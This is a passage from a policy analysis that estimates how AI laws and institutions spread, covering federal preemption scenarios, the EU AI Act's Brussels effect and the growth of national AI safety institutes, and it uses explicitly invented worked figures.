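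These clauses spare companies duplicate paperwork, but unlike preemption they leave the decision with the state. The June draft's 15-day deadline would have satisfied only California, while the July bill would probably satisfy all three states, including on audits. Both texts would override the state laws, however, so this difference hardly matters. The clauses, including Illinois's condition on audits, would be useful under a federal minimum standard such as the SAFE AI Act.

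Equivalence clauses also weaken the case for preemption in principle, because a company that can satisfy three states with one federal report faces less of a patchwork of state laws. The July bill's sponsors still complained about the patchwork. An estimate should therefore credit these clauses with lowering compliance costs, but give them very little credit for preventing preemption.

### Putting Congress into the estimate

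The estimate needs four possible outcomes: no federal law, an equal or stronger federal law, a weaker one that overrides the states, and an override with nothing in its place. For each, an analyst asks how likely it would be without the state law, how likely it is with the law, and how much better or worse it is than leaving the state law alone. The part of the diffusion effect that runs through Congress is then:

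Sum over outcomes of (chance with the law − chance without it) × value compared with no federal law

Every number in the following example is invented. In this example, only one state has a frontier law, and that law would reduce risk by 100 units over ten years if Congress did nothing.

| Outcome | Chance without the state law | Chance with it | Value compared with no federal law | Contribution |
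|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 70% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal or stronger federal law | 15% | 19% | +60 | +2.4 |
| Weaker federal law that overrides | 10% | 10% | −40 | 0 |
| Override with nothing in its place | 5% | 8% | −100 | −3.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | −0.6 |

The state law makes a good federal law 4 percentage points more likely, which adds 2.4 units of value. It also raises the chance of losing everything by 3 points, which subtracts 3.0 units. The net effect is −0.6 units, even though the law raises the chance of the good outcome more than the chance of the bad one.

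The chance that Congress would have acted anyway matters far more. If any federal law or override makes the state law redundant or void, the state law has an effect only in the 70% of cases where Congress would have done nothing, so its own effect is 70 units rather than 100. Adding the −0.6 gives a total of 69.4 and a multiplier of 0.99. An analyst who starts from 100 units overestimates the law's own effect by more than 40%, even before counting any influence on Congress.

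Small changes to the example are enough to reverse the sign of the net effect.

| Change to the example | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| The empty override becomes 2 points more likely, not 3 | +2.4 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| The good federal law becomes 6 points more likely, not 4 | +3.6 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| The good federal law adds 80 units, not 60 | +3.2 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
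| The empty override lasts only three of the ten years | +2.4 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| The good federal law adds only 30 units | +1.2 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

The last row could easily describe the July bill. If there is a 70% chance that the Commerce Department carries the bill out properly, which would gain 60 units, and a 30% chance that it doesn't, which would lose 40, the bill is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 units. An estimate should also subtract something for the stronger laws that states could no longer pass. For example, Illinois couldn't have introduced its audits if the bill had been in force since 2024.

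The evidence is too weak to choose between these rows with confidence. An empty override looks less likely than it did in mid-2025, because 99 senators voted to drop the moratorium and the House and Senate proposals of 2026 all included federal duties. A 3-point increase in its chance therefore seems too large an effect for one state law, and the net effect is more likely to be slightly positive than slightly negative. It is still small enough that an analyst could enter zero, with a range of about two units either way.

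The 4 points also can't be counted more than once. If the California, New York and Illinois laws were each credited with all 4, together they would appear to have made a good federal law 12 points more likely.

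## The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

An American developer that offers a model to people in Europe must follow the EU AI Act, whatever Congress decides. The act entered into force in August 2024, more than a year before California's governor signed SB 53. EU policymakers meant it as a blueprint for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. The act has probably changed how some companies handle their models outside Europe. But few governments have copied it, and the EU has postponed the part they were most likely to copy.

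One part of the AI Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Colorado borrowed the high-risk category for its 2024 act. Another part regulates general-purpose models, on which developers build chatbots and other products. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. The most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, are classed as posing systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

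The act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and are worded broadly. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, fills in the details. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission.

### Bradford's conditions, applied to frontier models

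Bradford listed the five conditions that Josephson later applied to California: a large market, the capacity to regulate, the will to set strict rules, targets that can't move away, and a product that companies can't easily split between markets.

Frontier models meet the conditions on market size and mobility. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. European users won't move abroad to use less regulated models. A developer could withhold a model from Europe, but it would lose its sales there.

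European rules are also stricter than American ones in most respects. CSIS found that they cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train models, tracked three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between that and the lower European threshold. The Code also covers risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. But it gives a company ten days to report a death, while New York allows 72 hours.

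The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. It has experienced regulators, but it postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Whether companies can treat Europe separately matters most. Siegmann and Anderljung compare a company's profits from selling its EU version everywhere with its profits from keeping a second version for other markets. Slightly simplified, the company will sell the EU version everywhere if:

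Revenue lost outside the EU + running costs of compliance outside the EU < cost of maintaining a second version

Suppose a safeguard costs nothing to run outside Europe but blocks some legitimate requests there, which loses the developer sales. A second version without the safeguard would cost $20 million a year to test and maintain. If the lost sales are $5 million, the developer will keep the safeguard everywhere. If they are $100 million, the developer will remove it outside Europe.

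*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about which case is typical. Christoph argues that companies can easily comply with AI rules separately in each market. Companies rebuilt their data systems to follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company can keep the same model in every market and change only the documents, and a second set of documents is cheap. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that the cost of customising models makes the Code a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. Each is probably right about different duties.

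### What the 2022 forecasts got right

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts three months before ChatGPT appeared, when the act was still a proposal. They expected companies to follow parts of it worldwide, especially large American companies with high-risk systems such as medical devices or software for managing workers. They expected the bans to have little such effect. The proposal had no special rules for foundation models, an earlier name for roughly what the act calls general-purpose models. But they thought companies would probably comply worldwide for some of these models if the final act covered them and complying meant changing a model early in its development.

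They also described four ways in which other governments might come to copy the act:

- Governments might adopt the EU's text because they thought it was good.
- The EU might promote its rules through international bodies.
- Companies that already complied might lobby for the same rules at home.
- The EU might use trade conditions or economic pressure, though this seemed implausible at the time.

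Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the US federal government to copy the EU, but they saw some chance that American states would. They did not expect a rival "Washington effect", because the United States seemed unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU.

Their main forecast, about high-risk systems, remains untested because the duties for those systems haven't begun. Their forecast about foundation models looks better, since the final act covers them and most leading American developers have signed the Code. Colorado did copy part of the act, but replaced its law before it took effect. The forecast about American rules has held for federal law, though New York is now stricter than the EU on some reporting deadlines.

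Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which Brookings published two months earlier, predicted a more limited effect, and so far that forecast has been more accurate. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Engler expected companies to vary a great deal in how well they could separate their European operations from the rest.

### What companies do outside Europe

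Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the act binds any provider whose models reach European users, wherever the provider is based. An American company that documents its model for a German customer is therefore obeying the law, and only what it does for people outside Europe counts as a Brussels effect.

| Duty in the act or the Code | Where companies probably apply it | Why |
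|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Worldwide | One trained model serves every market |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Worldwide | A thief could use a stolen copy anywhere |
| Safety framework | Worldwide | One document can also meet much of California's law |
| Copyright policy | Mostly worldwide | Companies choose training data before the model exists |
| Safeguards added after training | Either | Companies can switch some of them off by country |
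| Technical documentation | Europe | Extra paperwork is cheap to produce for one market |
| Reports of serious incidents | Europe | Other governments have their own forms and deadlines |

These are inferences from what each duty involves, and a company may behave differently. For example, it could test a model for Europe, find a danger and add a safeguard only in Europe.

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of overreach, and that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

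Meta still has to comply with the act despite refusing to sign the Code, as Euronews (2025) noted, and the European Commission requires companies outside the Code to prove compliance in some other way. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The list of signatories is therefore a poor measure of the act's reach. Signing is also weak evidence of how a company behaves elsewhere, because a company can sign to protect its European business and change nothing for other users. The major developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed.

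The act seems to have influenced companies outside the EU, but only a small share of those surveyed. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% of the companies had any formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the act, and 47% of those that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU. This last group is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and roughly a third of them are American.

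Hajdari describes these companies as having no legal obligation to follow the act, but a head office outside Europe doesn't exempt a company that sells there, and many of the 96 are technology firms with European customers. It is also much easier for a company to cite the act than to follow it. Even among the companies most engaged with the act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

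### Which countries borrowed from the act

Few governments have copied the AI Act as a whole. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found two laws in Peru that echo it, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Schwab and colleagues examined rules that bear on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

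South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil and Japan show how much the borrowing varies.

| Country | What resembles the EU act | What differs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for high-impact uses, transparency rules, safety duties for the largest models | No list of banned practices, low fines | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Levels of risk, with checks on high-risk systems before use | Three levels instead of four, and state support for the industry | In force since 1 March 2026 |
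| Brazil | Bans on some uses and duties for high-risk ones | Payment to copyright holders for training data | A bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| Japan | Little beyond general principles | No risk levels and no fines | In force since 2025 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the most useful case, because it covers frontier models as well as uses of AI. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places it in the tradition of the EU and Colorado acts. But the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* reports that only six of its 43 articles impose obligations on businesses, and that most of the others deal with government support for AI. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. Still, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check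 the rules before they launch a product in Korea.

Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called their safety duties for frontier models a world first. The EU's duties had begun more than five months earlier and California's three weeks earlier, so the claim can be true only of national laws. Korea also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the American figure, rather than the EU's 10^25, which suggests that Korean officials took at least the threshold from the United States.

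Vietnam and Brazil borrowed more of the EU's structure, though Brazil's law is still uncertain. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, describe the country as legislating. Japan's government had access to the same European text but chose a law that relies on voluntary cooperation.

Of the Act's ideas, sorting AI systems by risk has spread the most. A government could well have come up with it independently, since regulators already sort medicines and machines that way. Most of these countries, even those whose wording is close to the EU's, would probably have passed some AI law after ChatGPT, so the EU gets credit only for changing when they passed it or what it says. A copied law can also have very little effect. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries adopted rules like the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, although the directive had produced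 few significant court cases in Europe.

### The EU delays its own rules

On 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin, the EU published a law that postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the stated reason for the delay, which was to provide companies with the standards and guidance they need before the rules apply.

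American pressure may have contributed. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that the proposed changes did not go far enough, and tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further digital reforms. But the Omnibus left the general-purpose duties in force and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

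Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, warned in January that postponement would weaken the EU's ability to set world standards. That is plausible, but there is little sign yet that the delay has changed another country's law. Japan, South Korea and Vietnam had all passed their AI laws before the EU approved the delay. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Korea's whole act was in effect while the EU was still phasing in its own.

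If Brazil or another country with a pending bill wants to see results before it copies the EU, it will now learn almost nothing about the high-risk duties until 2028. In the meantime, companies that don't yet have to comply in Europe have no reason to ask their own governments for matching rules. The 16-month delay also reduces the act's direct effect, removing about 13% of the benefit from the standalone rules over the ten years from August 2026, and more if the EU postpones them again.

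### How much the GDPR spread

Supporters of the AI Act often point to the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports 179 in a count covering 240 jurisdictions. The GDPR can't account for all of these laws, because Sweden passed the first such national law in 1973.

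| Date | Countries with data privacy laws |
|---|---|
| January 2015, before the GDPR | 109 |
| January 2017, after its adoption but before it applied | 120 |
| March 2025 | 172 |

About 70% of the countries on the 2025 list already had a law in January 2017. The number of countries with one grew by about 5.5 a year in 2015 and 2016 and by about 6.3 a year from then until March 2025. If the earlier pace had continued, 45 of the 52 later countries would have passed laws anyway, which leaves about seven to attribute to the GDPR.

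Seven is a poor estimate of the EU's whole influence. The earlier pace may have been partly due to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which many countries followed, though some scholars credit an older treaty by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. Counting countries also misses the GDPR's largest effect, which was on the content of existing laws. Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions now matter more than first laws. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 privacy law in December 2024 with one that it explicitly aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA.

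The GDPR also changed what companies did. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the European rights both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere.

The AI Act lacks some of the GDPR's advantages. Many countries wanted privacy laws that the EU would accept, so that personal data could keep flowing from Europe. An AI law like the EU's brings no comparable reward. Crum adds that privacy was an old problem with established legal solutions, whereas governments are much less sure what to do about AI, so they are more likely to try different rules and learn from one another than to adopt one jurisdiction's answer. Crum calls this approach experimentalist governance.

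### Counting worldwide compliance once

As with California's laws, worldwide compliance with a European rule is part of that rule's own effect, and an estimate shouldn't count it again when another country copies the rule. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 units of risk reduction if companies followed it everywhere, including 15 units in Europe. Ten other countries, which account for 30 of the units, then copy it. If the rule is a safety duty on frontier models, companies already apply 80% of it worldwide. If it covers hiring software, they apply only 20%.

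| | Frontier safety duty | Hiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect of the EU rule | 83 | 32 |
| Wrong total, which adds all 30 units for the copies | 113 | 62 |
| Total if the EU caused every copy | 89 | 56 |
| Total if there is a one-in-four chance that it caused each copy | 84.5 | 38 |
| Multiplier on that last assumption | 1.02 | 1.19 |

For the frontier duty, the wrong total is 113 units, more than the rule could achieve with perfect compliance in every country. Companies were already giving the ten countries 24 of their 30 units, so the copies add only six. The same mistake is harder to spot for the hiring rule, because a total of 62 looks possible. Both multipliers would be lower still if some of the countries would have passed similar laws later anyway, or if they enforced the copies poorly.

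### One idea with several origins

Another error is to credit a single source with inventing the safety framework. Several AI companies wrote such policies voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a framework. The Code followed in July 2025 and SB 53 in September. Someone who studies any one of these might take the others for copies of it.

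CSIS concludes that the similarities probably did not come from the EU exporting its regulatory model. The same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on most of these texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, began chairing a group that helped write the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another such group and co-wrote the expert report that California's legislators used for SB 53. President Biden's 2023 executive order came before all the binding rules, and EU negotiators used its computing threshold as a benchmark.

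Suppose that publishing and following safety frameworks is worth 100 units. If four separate estimates each credit the whole benefit to a different source (company policies, the Seoul commitments, the Code and SB 53), they add up to 400. Now suppose that removing any one source would reduce the benefit by only 10 units, because the other three would remain. Ten units is then the correct estimate of how much would be lost without the Code, but the estimates for all four sources add up to only 40 of the 100 units.

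The EU's duties began five months before SB 53's, which gives a rough way to divide the credit. If California would have passed SB 53 anyway, the EU gets sole credit for the shared duties during those five months at most. After that, it gets credit for what the Code adds: the models between the two thresholds, the wider list of risks, the outside evaluations it requires in many cases, and a second government able to punish a company that breaks its promises. SB 53's own effect is also smaller because the EU already imposes the shared duties.

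### The case for a large effect and the case for a small one

People who expect a large European effect have a good argument about frontier models, because developers offer the same trained model worldwide. Nearly all the leading Western developers have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, and the EU has binding evaluation duties that most governments lack. If those duties lead a developer to find and fix a dangerous capability, people in Kenya benefit as much as people in France. Crum also suggests that regulation can make customers trust AI products more, which would give companies a reason to advertise outside the EU that they meet European standards.

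The effect may be small because the companies were already doing much of this, they can keep the extra documents in Europe, and American states now require similar frameworks. Few laws copy the act, and most of those are weaker. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, so penalties have had little time to change anything.

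The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about the act's own effect and the second is mainly about its diffusion effect. A multiplier of about 1.0 fits the evidence for the frontier duties, even if their own effect turns out to be large. A multiplier of 1.2 is reasonable for the high-risk rules, but before applying it an analyst should allow for the chance that the EU delays or weakens them again.

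Some critics think that spreading the act would do harm. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that it tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law that are poorly suited to the task. A country that copied this approach might give up a better one. Nagrath objects that compliance costs could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up. Almada and Radu's concern applies mostly to the high-risk rules, where a poor template could bring the multiplier below one. The harm Nagrath describes would reduce the act's own effect, but probably not by much for the frontier duties, since the largest developers can easily afford to write a safety framework that California requires anyway.

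## AI safety institutes: copying an institution

Governments copy institutions as well as laws. In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A year later both belonged to an international network of ten members. The member count overstates how quickly the institution has spread, because at least one member joined before it had announced an institute, and nearly all the known government testing of leading models before release happens in London and Washington.

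### Where the institutes came from

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea to a taskforce on advanced models that the British government announced in April 2023. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The paper treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers.

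| | Start | Money and staff | Work and legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Tests models and does research, no regulatory powers |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year, about a dozen staff in 2024 | Tests models and develops standards, no regulatory powers |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | Tests models and develops standards, no regulatory powers |
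| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the EU AI Act and evaluates models |
| Singapore | May 2024, from an existing centre | $37 million in 2022, before the centre took on this role | Research |
| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million pledged | Evaluations |
| France | By October 2024 | Unclear | Research and evaluations |

The British figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and the American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The rest describe what Araujo and colleagues found in 2024.

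South Korea, Kenya and Australia were the remaining three of the ten members when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement describes the members as institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country without an institute can be a member. Australia announced its institute a year later, with A$29.9 million in funding, according to the personal site hey.paris. India announced one in January 2025 but isn't a member. The only public budget line matched to the Indian institute on veda.ng, another personal site, is under $3 million. CEPA lists newer institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China.

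### How much of this came from Britain

The United States is a poor example of copying because it announced its institute in the same month as Britain. American officials may have taken the idea from British plans, but they could not have learned from the British institute's results.

Other governments also had their own reasons. In 2021 the EU started designing a body to govern AI, and it needed an office to enforce the AI Act whatever Britain did. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it already funded. Japan had led the G7's work on AI rules in 2023, though Araujo and colleagues still say the British process heavily influenced its institute. France kept the emphasis on evaluation but gave more weight to innovation.

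The summits may also make the institutes look more like copies of one another than they are. Governments used both Bletchley and the May 2024 summit in Seoul to make announcements about their institutes, and the network grew out of a statement they issued in Seoul. A summit, like the ChoicePoint scandal, can prompt many governments to act at once without any of them imitating another. Unlike the scandal, though, the British government chose to hold the Bletchley summit. An analyst can therefore count the summit's influence when valuing it together with the institute, but has to ask what the summit would have produced without the institute when valuing the institute alone.

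AI safety institutes have left more evidence of direct influence than most laws do. Some of that evidence is technical help, which *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) lists among the signs that one government influenced another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a UK-US agreement to build a common approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that other countries often set up their institutes with British help. Several of those institutes also use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. But when help arrives after a government has decided to act, it influences only what the government builds.

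### New names and changed missions

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two changes to the institute's mandate in 15 months and notes that ministers had created it without legislation. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes the shift to Britain aligning with new American priorities. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement from that month's summit in Paris.

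CSIS cites the renaming as a sign that safety has faded from the language of AI policy. That is a fair description of the language, but the institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. It still studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, how people could control them if they don't, and how they might manipulate users.

The American institute changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Members of Congress have proposed writing the centre into law, but until Congress does so, an administration can easily rename or redirect it.

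The centre gained access to more developers' models as it dropped "safety" from its name. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST, its parent agency, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do without them.

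Outsiders learn little from these tests. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The government finalised its framework for testing new models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some public work continues, such as a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale released in October through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

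The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lasted only days in April 2026, and the next lasted a few months. ABC News reported that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring more money.

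The network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls its coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing.

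That looks a little harsh now. The network still lists the United States as a member, and it presented its first guide to good practice at a 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. The guide is a modest product for ten governments to have made, but outside testing firms could use it.

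### Why counting institutes misleads

Sources disagree on how many jurisdictions have an AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues found seven in October 2024, a month before the network launched with ten members. CEPA lists 14. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have followed Britain, but they link to the government's announcement of the plan for a network, so they may be counting countries that agreed to cooperate rather than countries that set up an institute.

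Counting institutes gives the same weight to very different bodies. The UK institute has about nine times the American centre's budget, and in October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new money alone is several times Canada's whole pledge.

Money doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. One official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to some American organisations without giving it to the UK institute. The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course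 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The British institute went without that access for 17 days. Its staff and budget hadn't changed, and every count of institutes would have included it, but it couldn't do its best-known job on the newest American models. It has no legal power to demand access to them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that no first-wave institute can make a developer pause a release either. A smaller institute in a country that matters less to American developers would be in an even weaker position.

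When a second institute has staff and access, its value depends on how its tests differ from the first one's. Suppose a new model has 20 serious flaws and the first institute finds 12. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that different methods find flaws independently.

| Second institute | Flaws it finds | Already found by the first | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled, with its own methods | 12 | 7 | 5 |
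| Equally skilled, running the same tests | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Much weaker, with its own methods | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing Inspect makes it cheaper to start an institute, but if institutes also share their tests, they will miss the same flaws. Still, an institute that repeats another's tests can catch mistakes in them and serve as a backup, as New York's law does for California's. When the American centre stopped publishing, the British one could still publish its own findings.

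An institute that never sees an unreleased model can also be valuable if its own government listens to it. It could tell a health ministry which published test results to trust before hospitals buy a system. In guidance published by the network, the French institute advises testers with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform and ask what result would change that decision.

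The British institute shows how close to government such advice can get. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026. An estimate would need evidence that the advice changed a decision, which neither fact provides.

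### Measures that fit better

Three measures would be more informative than the number of institutes: how many models an institute tests before release, how many of its findings lead to changes in a release, and how many tests it runs jointly with others.

The published figures on testing are hard to compare. The UK institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but it tests models before and after release. The American total of 40 counts evaluations, and one model can go through several. Both bodies should publish how many models they tested before release and how long they had to test each one.

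The best evidence that any institute has made people safer is a case where its findings changed a release. CEPA reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

Even so, an analyst shouldn't credit Britain with all of those fixes. OpenAI tests its own models, the American centre had an agreement to test them too, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. If there were 12 vulnerabilities and an even chance that someone else would have found each one in time, the institute gets credit for six. Some of those six may also have mattered little, if a user would still have needed rare skills or materials to do harm.

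Counting findings could tempt an institute to report trivial ones. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason to keep embarrassing findings quiet, and Araujo and colleagues note the worry that closeness to industry might affect institutes' impartiality. Canada's institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, withholding only details that would help someone misuse a model. If institutes followed that advice, outsiders could check the counts.

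Joint tests measure what the network itself adds. They should be given the most weight when two institutes test the same model separately and then compare results, because the comparison can reveal errors in either institute's methods. A joint exercise on a model that is already public, like the one Britain and America planned in 2024, can improve later tests but comes too late to affect that model's release.

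### Ten contributors or two?

Supporters of the network can point to its smaller members' contributions. Hospitals and banks need to know how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it, and Singapore's institute wrote its paper on this. Countries can also test different languages and hold different secret information about threats. CEPA adds that governments don't want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

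The argument that one or two bodies provide most of the benefit is stronger for tests of frontier models. Most of the agreements with leading developers are British or American, as are most of the large totals of completed evaluations. CEPA argues for national institutes but concludes that London is the best place for an independent review. It also warns that companies will face a confusing patchwork of tests if every government develops its own standards.

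Anyone estimating the institutes' value can reasonably give the British and American bodies nearly all the credit for finding flaws before release. The network's other members also deserve some credit for work on testing methods and advice to governments, though there is little public evidence of how much. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that he doubts any single outside tester could set global standards. That is a good reason to keep the network even if most of its members do little testing.

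### What Britain's founding decision can take credit for

The effects of Britain's own institute make up most of what Britain can defensibly claim. They include better decisions by the British government and fixes to models used worldwide, excluding fixes for flaws that others would have caught. They also include the savings from Inspect for testers abroad who would have existed anyway.

The diffusion effect looks much smaller. The table covers ten years with invented inputs and leaves out the EU AI Office because the AI Act would have required something like it.

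| | Chance that Britain influenced it | Years brought forward | Value per year, compared with the UK institute's own effect | Added to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Seven other network members | 50% each | 3 | 3% each | 0.03 |

The multiplier is about 1.04, whereas counting the network's members would give 10. Suppose instead there was a 50% chance that Britain influenced the United States and a 75% chance that it influenced each of the others. If Britain also brought the American centre forward by three years and the others by five, and each of the others was worth 5% as much as the UK institute, the multiplier would still be only about 1.2.

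It could also be below 1. If Britain's example persuaded even one government to set up a voluntary institute when it would otherwise have passed a binding law, that loss could outweigh everything in the table. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but an institute is cheaper than a law and companies object to it less, so a cautious range runs from a little below 1 to about 1.2.

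## Crediting the research behind a law

A foundation can pay for research that helps others pass a law. Valuing that research means working out how much it changed the law, then sharing the credit with everyone else the law needed. California's SB 53 is a useful case because the governor commissioned a report on the subject, and legislators then said they were following it.

### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

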